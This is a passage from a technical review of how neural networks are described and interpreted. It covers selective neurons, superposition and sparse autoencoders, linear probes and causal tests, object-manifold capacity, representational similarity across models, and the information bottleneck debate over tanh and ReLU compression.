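An 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, normally reached an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With $\alpha$ at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Accuracy didn't return to its original level until selectivity had fallen to 0.12. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost 2% in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at the highest setting.

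The penalty could have moved the selective signal from single units to combinations of units, which it does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations they could find, and these also became less selective as the penalty grew. The experiment covers only image classifiers, but it strongly suggests that these networks learn more class-selective units than they need.

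Networks may develop class-selective neurons because of how training begins. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning in the first few passes through the data. Some selective neurons in a trained network could therefore be left over from a stage when they were useful, which would explain their origin but not their present function.

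The three ablation and training studies are compatible because each measured something different. Morcos and colleagues measured total performance, which hides damage to a few classes, and Zhou and colleagues measured that damage. Leavitt and Morcos asked whether some other network could perform well without selective units. A network can depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if another network, trained to spread the information out, does just as well. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

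*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that studying selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. That seems right if the goal is a general theory of how networks classify images, but too strong for an engineer who has to repair the network containing the bed unit.

### Three features in two neurons

All of these studies compared neurons with classes. A network may represent thousands of finer properties of its input, called features, and it may have more of them than it has neurons. Suppose a layer in a language model has two neurons, P and Q, and the model needs to register three unrelated things about a text:

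| Feature in the text | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citation | 1 | 0 |
| Baseball | 0 | 1 |
| Korean | 1 | 1 |

Each feature has its own direction in the plane of P and Q, and the direction for Korean overlaps with the other two. Three neurons in the next layer can still tell the features apart:

$$\text{legal} = \max(0, P - Q) \qquad \text{baseball} = \max(0, Q - P) \qquad \text{Korean} = \max(0, P + Q - 1)$$

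For a Korean text, P and Q are both 1, so these neurons output 0, 0 and 1. For a legal citation, the neurons output 1, 0 and 0.

This arrangement is called superposition. P is active for both legal citations and Korean, so someone who studied P alone would look for a connection between them and find none. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The three features are distinct in the layer, but none of them can be read from P alone.

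With superposition, features get confused when they occur together. A text with a legal citation and some baseball sets both P and Q to 1, and the next layer treats this as Korean. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, that happens in 1 text in 10,000, whereas a network that left Korean out would miss it in 1 text in 100. If each feature appeared in half of all texts, the confusion would affect a quarter of them, so superposition works best for rare features. Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks with more features than neurons and found that superposition appeared when the features were rare.

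If large networks work this way, the right unit of description would be a direction in a layer's activation space, rather than a single neuron or the whole layer. Researchers would then have to find out which directions the network uses.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for those directions. Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations at one point inside it. Each record is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with one number per neuron (or per coordinate, since researchers often record from places other than neurons). The autoencoder then does two things to it:

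$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{enc}) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{dec}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

The first step, the encoder, turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a list $\mathbf{f}$ that is usually many times longer. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$ from $\mathbf{f}$. The columns of $\mathbf{W}^{dec}$, which together form the dictionary, are directions in the model's activation space, and the entries of $\mathbf{f}$ set how much of each direction to add.

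Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $\mathbf{x}$. The second penalizes use of the dictionary, which pushes most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ to zero for any given text. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. A common variant, TopK, replaces the penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest entries. Researchers then look at the texts for which an entry is most active and describe what those texts have in common, or have a language model do so.

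The three neurons that read out P and Q are already an encoder of this kind. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) and every direction in the dictionary has length 1. One unit of "legal" plus one of "baseball" rebuilds the activations exactly, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. The Korean direction, (0.71, 0.71), multiplied by 1.41 also rebuilds them, with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a separate entry for Korean, which is correct here, but it would wrongly do the same if the text really contained a citation and some baseball.

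The idea comes from the study of vision. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild patches of natural photographs from a few entries at a time, and the entries came to resemble the edges that Hubel and Wiesel's cells respond to. Their work drew partly on Barlow's proposal about using few active cells. Signal processing has a similar method, the sparse modelling that Michael Elad presented at DeepMath, which runs a new calculation for every signal to find the best few entries. A sparse autoencoder replaces that calculation with a single pass through the encoder, which is faster but can miss the best choice.

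### Are the dictionary entries the natural units?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the features a model really uses. According to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, such a list would have to be unique and complete, and its entries would have to be atomic, meaning they don't break down into smaller ones.

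They tested completeness on the language model GPT-2 Small, using eight autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary one by one to a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder already covered an entry, adding it made the reconstruction worse, because the same information counted twice. But many entries improved the reconstruction because they supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

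Bigger dictionaries had a different problem. Imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have one entry for each colour and each shape, six in all, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A large one can have an entry for each of the nine combinations and use only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty but adds no information. To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in the first one's dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four simpler entries on average. The entry for Albert Einstein was rebuilt from entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

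As a check, they gave a language model the descriptions of the simpler entries and asked it which of five original entries they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the simpler entries accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original directions. The model under study may also still handle Einstein as a single thing in its later steps, even though the Einstein direction is partly a sum of others. The experiment is better evidence that researchers will have to choose the dictionary size themselves. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

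Sparse autoencoders did worse on uniqueness, because the dictionary they learn depends on their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only those weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions were close. With about 32,000 entries and the small language model Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. With 131,000 entries and the larger Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of the entries in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries had good descriptions, so we can't identify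 the reproducible entries by checking which ones make sense to a human.

The figures depend on how one trains the autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported results that held up when the random seed changed. Paulo and Belrose point out that such earlier work used smaller dictionaries and the penalty on $\mathbf{f}$ instead of TopK, and they too found more overlap with the penalty. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. One would expect larger dictionaries to increase the overlap if they were converging on a true list of features.

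A newer result makes the disagreement between seeds look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each entry is to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The entries that reappear account for most of the reconstruction of the activations and most of the effect on the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or form. But they aren't just noise, because groups of them span the same small region of activation space in every run, though each run divides that region differently. For this part of the network, the reproducible unit is the region, and there may be no answer to which single directions are the real ones.

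All these comparisons assume there is something in the model to find. Researchers can check this with a language model whose weights are random, since it has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the scores commonly used to judge descriptions of entries don't separate trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, from random ones. This is probably because text has structure of its own, and even random weights turn similar words into similar activations. An autoencoder can pick up that structure and produce entries that are easy to describe. A high description score therefore isn't evidence that an entry reflects anything the model learned, although entries from a trained model may still be meaningful. To get such evidence, researchers have to change the entry and see whether the model's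 output changes as the description predicts.

### Were neurons written off too soon?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because they believed that single neurons each mixed too many signals to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Each layer of a language model includes a block of neurons followed by a matrix that mixes their activations. Earlier studies treated the matrix's outputs as the "neurons", although each output blends the activations of thousands of neurons. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately before the mixing, so there is some reason to expect meaningful signals to line up with single neurons, but no such reason to expect this of the matrix's outputs.

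Arora and colleagues compared the kinds of unit on Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar test. The model should score "are" above "is" after "The parents", and "is" above "are" after "The parent". For each kind of unit, they ranked units by their estimated effect on the gap between the two scores, kept the top ones, and fixed the rest at their average activation. A good set preserves the full model's gap, and removing that set makes the gap disappear.

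Using the neurons themselves instead of the mixed outputs shrank the set needed by a factor of about 100, but neurons still did slightly worse than sparse autoencoders. The remaining difference came from the ranking method, integrated gradients, which Tanaka and colleagues used on the retina model. With a newer method that holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly and did as well as the autoencoder entries. Additional tests on two Gemma models supported this result. Neurons also have the advantage of being actual parts of the model, while an autoencoder always leaves some of the activations unexplained.

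The comparison used one publicly available set of autoencoders, and better ones might have outperformed the neurons. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for a person to understand easily. Their result is still a problem for anyone who proposes a new kind of dictionary without showing that it beats plain neurons.

This result is less of a problem for superposition than it may seem, because a few hundred neurons can control a model's choice of verb even if each of them also does several unrelated things elsewhere. Suppose someone tests the two-neuron layer only on texts about law or baseball. P will track legal citations exactly, one neuron will be enough for each feature, and the tester will conclude that the layer doesn't need a dictionary. The tester will miss that P is also active for Korean, because the test contains none. Sentences built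 from four templates, in which only singular and plural change, are a similarly narrow test. Finding out whether the neurons that control verb choice also do other things would require measuring their activity on ordinary text.

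## Describing a network layer by layer: the geometry of object categories

Researchers who study neurons or dictionary entries have to divide a layer's activity into parts, and they disagree about which parts are right. They can instead measure how the whole layer arranges its inputs. In the counting network, the hidden layer moves the four corners of a square so that a straight line can separate the two classes. A layer of an image network rearranges thousands of photographs in a space with thousands of dimensions, so nobody can check the result by drawing it.

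### Reading a layer with a linear probe

One way to check is to let a computer look for the line. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of each layer:

$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Here $h_k$ is the vector of activations at layer $k$, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and biases, and softmax turns the scores into a probability for each class. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged, and Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers. In the counting network, a probe on the two inputs can get at most three of the four cases right, while one on the hidden layer can get all four.

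They applied probes to ResNet-50, an image network with 16 blocks of layers, trained on ImageNet. The probes' error fell almost steadily, from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. To keep the probes small, they pooled each filter's activations over the whole image into one number, so the probe on the first block received 256 numbers and the probe on the last received 2,048. The extra numbers may explain some of the drop in error, but they can't explain all of it, because the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks that all have 1,024 filters.

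No layer can add information about the image beyond what it receives from the previous layer, so the falling error means that the class became easier to decode.

### Readable but unused

A probe can't establish that a network uses the information the probe finds. For example, the difference network adds up its two hidden activations. If exactly one input is on, a probe on the hidden layer can identify which one, because a different neuron is active in each case. But the network doesn't use this information, since swapping the two activations leaves the sum unchanged.

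Language models show the same gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a property, such as the tense of a verb, with models whose task didn't. Probes for the property did about equally well on both. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually detects how common a word is. A probe may also memorise words. To catch memorisation, researchers use control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they give every word a random label and test how well the probe learns these labels. If it learns them nearly as well as the real labels, its accuracy on the real ones means little.

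Control tasks test only the probe. To find out whether the network uses the information the probe reads, researchers have to change the activations. Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a vision transformer that counts shapes. The network cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch at every layer, along with a summary vector from which it computes the answer. Huang and Chang ran the network on two images that differed by one object, copied a single vector from one run into the other, and checked whether the count changed. They also trained probes to read the count from the same vectors.

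| Vector | Depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | Middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Patch with an object | Final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Middle layers | About 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Final layers | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

A likely explanation is that the patches are still passing information to the summary vector in the middle layers, so they soon overwrite whatever an experimenter copies into it. By the final layers the patches have stopped passing information, so the count can still be read from them but no longer reaches the summary vector. Huang and Chang call this account preliminary, and it is based on one small network and 20 pairs of very simple images.

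Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into dictionary entries. They ranked the entries by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 entries in the two rankings shared only 12. Removing shared entries changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing entries that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On statements held out of the ranking, the difference was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%. Some difference is expected anyway, because the shared entries were chosen partly for their effect on the answer. The experiment does show that reading off a probe's weights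 is a poor way to find what the model uses.

### How many objects a layer can keep apart

A probe also tests only one way of sorting the inputs. Neuroscientists who study vision wanted a measure that covers any sorting, and they built it from the idea of an object manifold. Photographs of dogs in different poses and lighting produce different activation vectors in a layer, and the set of all these vectors is the dog manifold. If a layer responded only to the kind of object, each manifold would be a single point.

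Suppose a layer has $N$ neurons and represents $P$ objects, each assigned at random to group A or group B. A hyperplane (the $N$-dimensional equivalent of a line dividing a plane) separates the groups if every A manifold lies entirely on one side and every B manifold on the other. When $P$ and $N$ are large, such a hyperplane almost always exists if $P/N$ is below a critical value, and almost never exists above it. That value, $\alpha_c$, is the manifold capacity, or the number of separable objects per neuron.

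For single points the capacity is 2. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many groupings of $P$ points a hyperplane through the origin can separate, provided the points have no special alignment:

$$\text{share of groupings} = \frac{1}{2^{P-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{P-1}{k}$$

This is also the probability of getting at most $N-1$ heads in $P-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With 1,000 neurons and 2,000 points, it is the chance of at most 999 heads in 1,999 tosses, which is exactly one half. With the same number of neurons, the probability is about 99% for 1,900 points and about 1% for 2,100.

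Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, extended the calculation to objects that have a size. If each object is a line segment in a random direction, the capacity is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_c} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan R$$

where $R$, the radius, measures the segment's extent relative to the spacing between the objects' centres. At $R = 1$ the two ends of a segment are uncorrelated, so separating one segment is as hard as separating two random points, and the capacity halves. If the segments grow into endless lines, the hyperplane has to run parallel to all of them. Each line then uses up one of the $N$ dimensions, which leaves $N - P$ for separating $P$ points, so $P = 2(N - P)$ and the capacity is 2/3. Objects that vary in more directions cost more:

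| Each object is | Capacity | Objects that 1,000 neurons can separate |
|---|---|---|
| A point | 2 | 2,000 |
| A segment of radius 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| An endless line | 2/3 | 667 |
| A 20-dimensional ball of radius 1 | 2/21 | 95 |
| An 80-dimensional ball of radius 1 | 2/81 | 25 |

For balls with many dimensions $D$ and a radius that isn't very small, Chung and colleagues give the approximation $\alpha_c \approx (1 + 1/R^2)/D$.

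### Image networks from the pixels to the last layer

The dog manifold can be treated as a ball for this purpose, even though it isn't one. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that the separating hyperplane depends on at most one point from each manifold, called its anchor point. The anchor point changes when the objects are grouped differently. The manifold's effective radius measures how far its anchor points spread from its centre, and its effective dimension measures how many directions they spread in. Balls with the same effective radius and dimension had nearly the same capacity as the real manifolds.

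Cohen and colleagues measured three networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They took 50 classes at a time and sampled 4,096 neurons from each layer. For the most typical images of each class, the dimension fell from above 80 in AlexNet's early layers to about 20 in its last, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. With these values, the approximation for balls gives a capacity of about 0.019 in the early layers and 0.128 in the last, nearly seven times as much.

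Most of that gain comes from the change in dimension. If the radius had stayed at 1.4, the formula would still give 0.076, or 59% of the final value. Cohen and colleagues did this comparison properly, with the radius fixed at its value in the pixels, and got 55% for the last layers. The manifolds' centres also became less correlated from layer to layer, which raised the capacity.

Two controls suggest that the improvement comes from training. An untrained AlexNet showed very little improvement on the same images. When Cohen and colleagues shuffled the images among the classes, capacity stayed flat throughout the trained network. The real classes were about as hard to separate as the shuffled ones in the raw pixels, but their capacity was about ten times as high in the last layers.

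Capacity rose only slightly through most of the early layers and steeply near the end. The Simons Foundation reported that most of the learning takes place in the final layers, but the measurements don't establish this. Capacity depends on several quantities at once, and changes in early layers can contribute to a gain that appears only later. The dimension, for example, rose in the middle layers before it fell.

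Cohen and colleagues also made simpler manifolds by shifting or shearing a single image. The first convolutional layer removed much of this variation, as expected of a layer that applies the same filters across the whole image. The capacity for the most strongly distorted images rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, its raw value depends on how many images represent each class, because a class of $M$ images can't have a capacity below $2/M$. The value is therefore mainly informative when compared with the value for shuffled classes. Second, it averages over random groupings of the classes, most of which have no practical use. A layer that puts all dog breeds close together loses capacity, even though this helps separate animals from vehicles.

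Capacity has the same main limitation as the probe. Cohen and colleagues artificially enlarged the manifolds and found that capacity fell, which confirms that size matters for separating objects. They did not pass the enlarged manifolds to the next layer to see whether the network made more mistakes.

### Following a network through training

Researchers have since used capacity to measure how much a network learns about its task. Theorists distinguish lazy training, in which a network's internal features barely change, from rich training, in which they change substantially. Accuracy rises in both, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained image networks with a setting that moves them gradually from lazy to rich, and found that capacity rose more when training was richer. They also proved that, in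 a two-layer network after one step of gradient descent, capacity increases with step size and accuracy increases with capacity.

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) found a related difference in networks that learned the counting network's task from continuous inputs, with some inputs left out of training. Networks with rich training formed low-dimensional representations and answered correctly for the missing inputs, while those with lazy training formed high-dimensional representations that depended on the random starting weights and failed on the missing inputs.

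The radius and dimension are often more informative than the capacity. *Neural population geometry* (2021) notes that a larger radius can be offset by a lower dimension. For example, a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1 and a 50-dimensional ball of radius 0.5 both have a capacity of about 0.1. Chou and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on decision tasks from neuroscience. Different kinds of starting weights led to the same final capacity, but some networks reached it with smaller manifolds and others with lower-dimensional ones. In an image network, the geometry went through at least four stages during training, although accuracy levelled off early.

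Their most practical result is about classes that a network wasn't trained on. They trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted a probe to the last layer to recognise the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Richer training helped at first, but in the richest setting the probe's accuracy collapsed, even though the networks still did well on CIFAR-10. In one architecture, the manifolds of the new classes grew larger and their directions of variation became more aligned with the centres. In another, their dimension increased. The geometry describes each failure well, but an engineer working with a third architecture wouldn't know which of these changes to look for.

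Neuroscientists have also used the measure. *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* applies it to recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* uses it to see what a network gains from early training on the waves of activity that cross a developing retina. *Digital twins for understanding mechanisms of learning disabilities* computes it at every layer of networks that model children who struggle with arithmetic. Chou and colleagues worked with image and recurrent networks, and they list transformers as still to be explored.

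### Is a layer a natural unit?

Programmers define layers for their own convenience, so a layer may not be the best unit to measure. Cohen and colleagues found that single operations had mixed effects. Replacing negative values with zero usually reduced the radius and the correlations but raised the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch, reduced the radius and the dimension but usually raised the correlations. Convolution alone followed no clear pattern. Only the standard sequence of convolution, zeroing and pooling consistently reduced the correlations, and it tended to reduce the radius and dimension as well. The sequence is therefore a better unit of description than its individual operations, if a unit should do one recognisable job.

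Newer networks have shortcut connections, which complicate a layer-by-layer description. A block in ResNet-50 or in a language model computes a change $r(x)$ to its input $x$ and passes on $x + r(x)$. The next block therefore receives what all the earlier blocks contributed, along with this block's change.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) tested how much single layers matter by deleting layers from language models, or swapping neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next word. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, and changes to the middle layers did the least. The counting network, by contrast, doesn't work at all without its hidden layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested dividing language models into four broad stages of several layers each. However,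 average accuracy may hide some of the harm, as it hid the loss of accuracy on bedrooms when Zhou and colleagues removed the bed unit.

These results count against treating each layer as a separate step in a procedure. They are less of a problem for probes and capacity, which describe the running total at some depth rather than one block's contribution. Later layers receive all their input through that total, however many layers built it, so it is still a sensible place to measure. In a transformer, though, the total is spread over many positions. Huang and Chang found that the network used the vectors at some positions in a layer but not others, even when a probe could read the count from vectors the network did not use. Anyone studying a transformer therefore has to choose a position as well as a depth.

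### Does the geometry belong to the network or to the data?

A layer's geometry might reflect the photographs more than the network that processes them. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) made a strong claim of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that as models grow more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality.

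The evidence depends on the method used to compare two layers whose neurons don't correspond to each other. Researchers take pictures with captions, give the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, and compare how the two models arrange the items. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. A local measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds each item's ten closest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both.

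Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large models can score higher than small ones by chance. With a limited number of items, CKA is above zero even for two sets of random vectors, and this baseline rises with the number of neurons in a layer. The local measure's baseline doesn't depend on width, and is 10/1,023, or about 1%, for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models, which have more pairs of layers to compare, are more likely to get a high score by chance.

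Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that no real correspondence remains, and repeat the entire analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, $\tau$, becomes the new zero:

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s_{obs} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

An observed similarity of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. With a threshold of 0.45 it becomes zero.

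Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agree more on which items are close to each other, but there is little evidence that they agree on the distances. Gröger and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since models that shared the full geometry would also share neighbours. Because some correlation remains for CKA, the global version of the hypothesis is unsupported rather than refuted.

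*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, goes further and warns that the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlation for representation. The warning fits the global scores better than the local ones, which held up in a test designed to remove chance agreement. But even local agreement doesn't require a model of reality. Photographs of lighthouses resemble each other, as do captions about lighthouses, so any competent model of photographs or captions will group the lighthouse ones together.

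On this evidence, the data largely determine which inputs are close together in capable models. Capacity depends on the radius and dimension of the manifolds, which depend more on the particular network and its training, as seen in the recurrent networks with different starting weights. Two models can therefore give inputs nearly all the same neighbours and still differ in how many objects they can separate per neuron.

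## Describing a network by its statistics: the information bottleneck dispute

The geometry of a layer describes where its activation vectors lie. A more abstract description measures only how much information those vectors carry about the input and the correct answer. In 2017 researchers in Jerusalem claimed that changes in these two quantities during training explain why deep networks do well on new data. Other groups soon found that the quantities depended heavily on the measurement method.

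### Counting bits

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a variable, in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other:

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|T)$$

The counting network's four possible inputs are equally likely, and its output is 1 for half of them, so our uncertainty about the output is 1 bit before we look inside. The neuron $h_2$ is active a quarter of the time, and if we see only that it is active, we know the output is 0. If we see that it is inactive, three inputs remain possible, two of them with output 1, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. On average, seeing $h_2$ leaves 0.69 bits, so it carries 0.31 bits about the output.

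The neuron $h_1$ has a class selectivity of 0 but carries the full bit, because the output is 1 exactly when $h_1$ is 1. Mutual information measures any kind of dependence, not only a difference in averages.

We can also treat the whole hidden layer as one variable $T$. It carries 1.5 bits about the input $X$ and 1 bit about the output $Y$. The extra half bit distinguishes "none on" from "both on", which doesn't affect $Y$.

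Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a way to weigh these two quantities in 1999. Their information bottleneck looks for the representation $T$ that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth. With $\beta = 3$, an exact copy of the input scores 2 − 3 = −1, the hidden layer scores −1.5 and the bare answer scores −2. Lower is better, so the ideal representation keeps the answer and discards everything else. If $\beta$ is below 1, a bit about the label isn't worth its cost, and the best choice is a constant that carries no information at all.

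The difference network's hidden layer uses its spare half bit to record which of the two inputs is on, but it gets exactly the same scores, so the scores can't distinguish the two algorithms.

### Fitting, then compression

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) chose mutual information partly because it ignores how individual neurons encode information. They argued that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless because a huge number of different networks perform equally well.

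Their small networks took 12 binary digits as input, representing 12 points on a sphere. The label followed a rule that rotating the sphere doesn't affect, and about half of the 4,096 possible inputs had the label 1. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly straight around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1.

To measure the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with the number of its bin. Two input patterns that gave the same list of bin numbers counted as producing the same state of the layer. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, a layer with a different state for each one carries 12 bits of information about the input, and it carries less if any patterns share a state.

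Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different starting weights and plotted how much information each layer carried about the input and the label during training. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and thought it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

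Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also proposed that noise in training was the cause. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each step from a random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. Early in training, most batches pushed the weights in a similar direction. After about 350 passes through the data, the error was small and the noise dominated, so the weights began to move randomly. They argued that this random movement removes information about the input that isn't needed to keep the error low.

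They used the same idea to explain why depth helps. If compression time grows exponentially with the amount compressed, dividing the compression among layers is faster. Compressing by 6 units in a single layer takes time proportional to $e^6$, or about 403, while six layers that each compress by 1 unit take $6e$, or about 16. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer still did poorly after 10,000 passes, while one with six hidden layers carried all the relevant information at its output within 400.

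One of their results fits the theory less well. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also destroyed information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression.

### A different activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). They then replaced tanh with the rectified linear function (ReLU), $\max(0, x)$, which the counting network also uses. ReLU has no upper limit, so they divided the range of activations seen in training into 100 bins. The compression phase disappeared from every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and when they estimated the information in two other ways.

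A single neuron is enough to explain it. Saxe and colleagues fed a normally distributed input $X$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, through one weight $w$ into a tanh neuron, and sorted the output into 30 bins. Since the output follows from the input, the measured information is just the entropy of the bins:

$$I(X;T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{30} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of landing in bin $i$. Working this out for four weights gives:

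| Weight $w$ | Inputs in the two end bins | Measured information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits |

When a tanh neuron's weight is small, all its outputs fall into the few bins around zero. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over all 30 bins and then collect in the bins at the two ends. Eventually the bin shows only whether the input was positive or negative, which is 1 bit of information. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls even without noise.

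Yet the neuron that showed compression has lost no information, because it gives every input a different output. With a weight of 10, an input of 0.3 gives 0.9951 and an input of 0.5 gives 0.9999. Both outputs fall in the top bin, but the next layer receives the numbers themselves, not the bins. ReLU, which showed no compression, does discard information, because it turns every negative input into zero.

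Saxe and colleagues also eliminated the compression in most layers of the same tanh network by changing only the bins. They placed the bin edges closer together near −1 and 1, where tanh is flat.

### Generalisation without compression

Saxe and colleagues found that compression did not go along with good performance on new data. Their ReLU networks generalised well without compressing, while a tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns kept compressing as it overfitted. They also trained linear networks, whose neurons apply no nonlinear function. One of these generalised well and another overfitted badly, but neither compressed.

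Noise in the training steps did not cause the compression. Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness by computing each step from the entire training set, and the tanh networks compressed just as before. In ReLU networks, the training steps also shifted from agreeing between batches to being noisy, but the networks did not compress. These results undercut the proposed explanation of why depth speeds up training, though the speed-up may be real.

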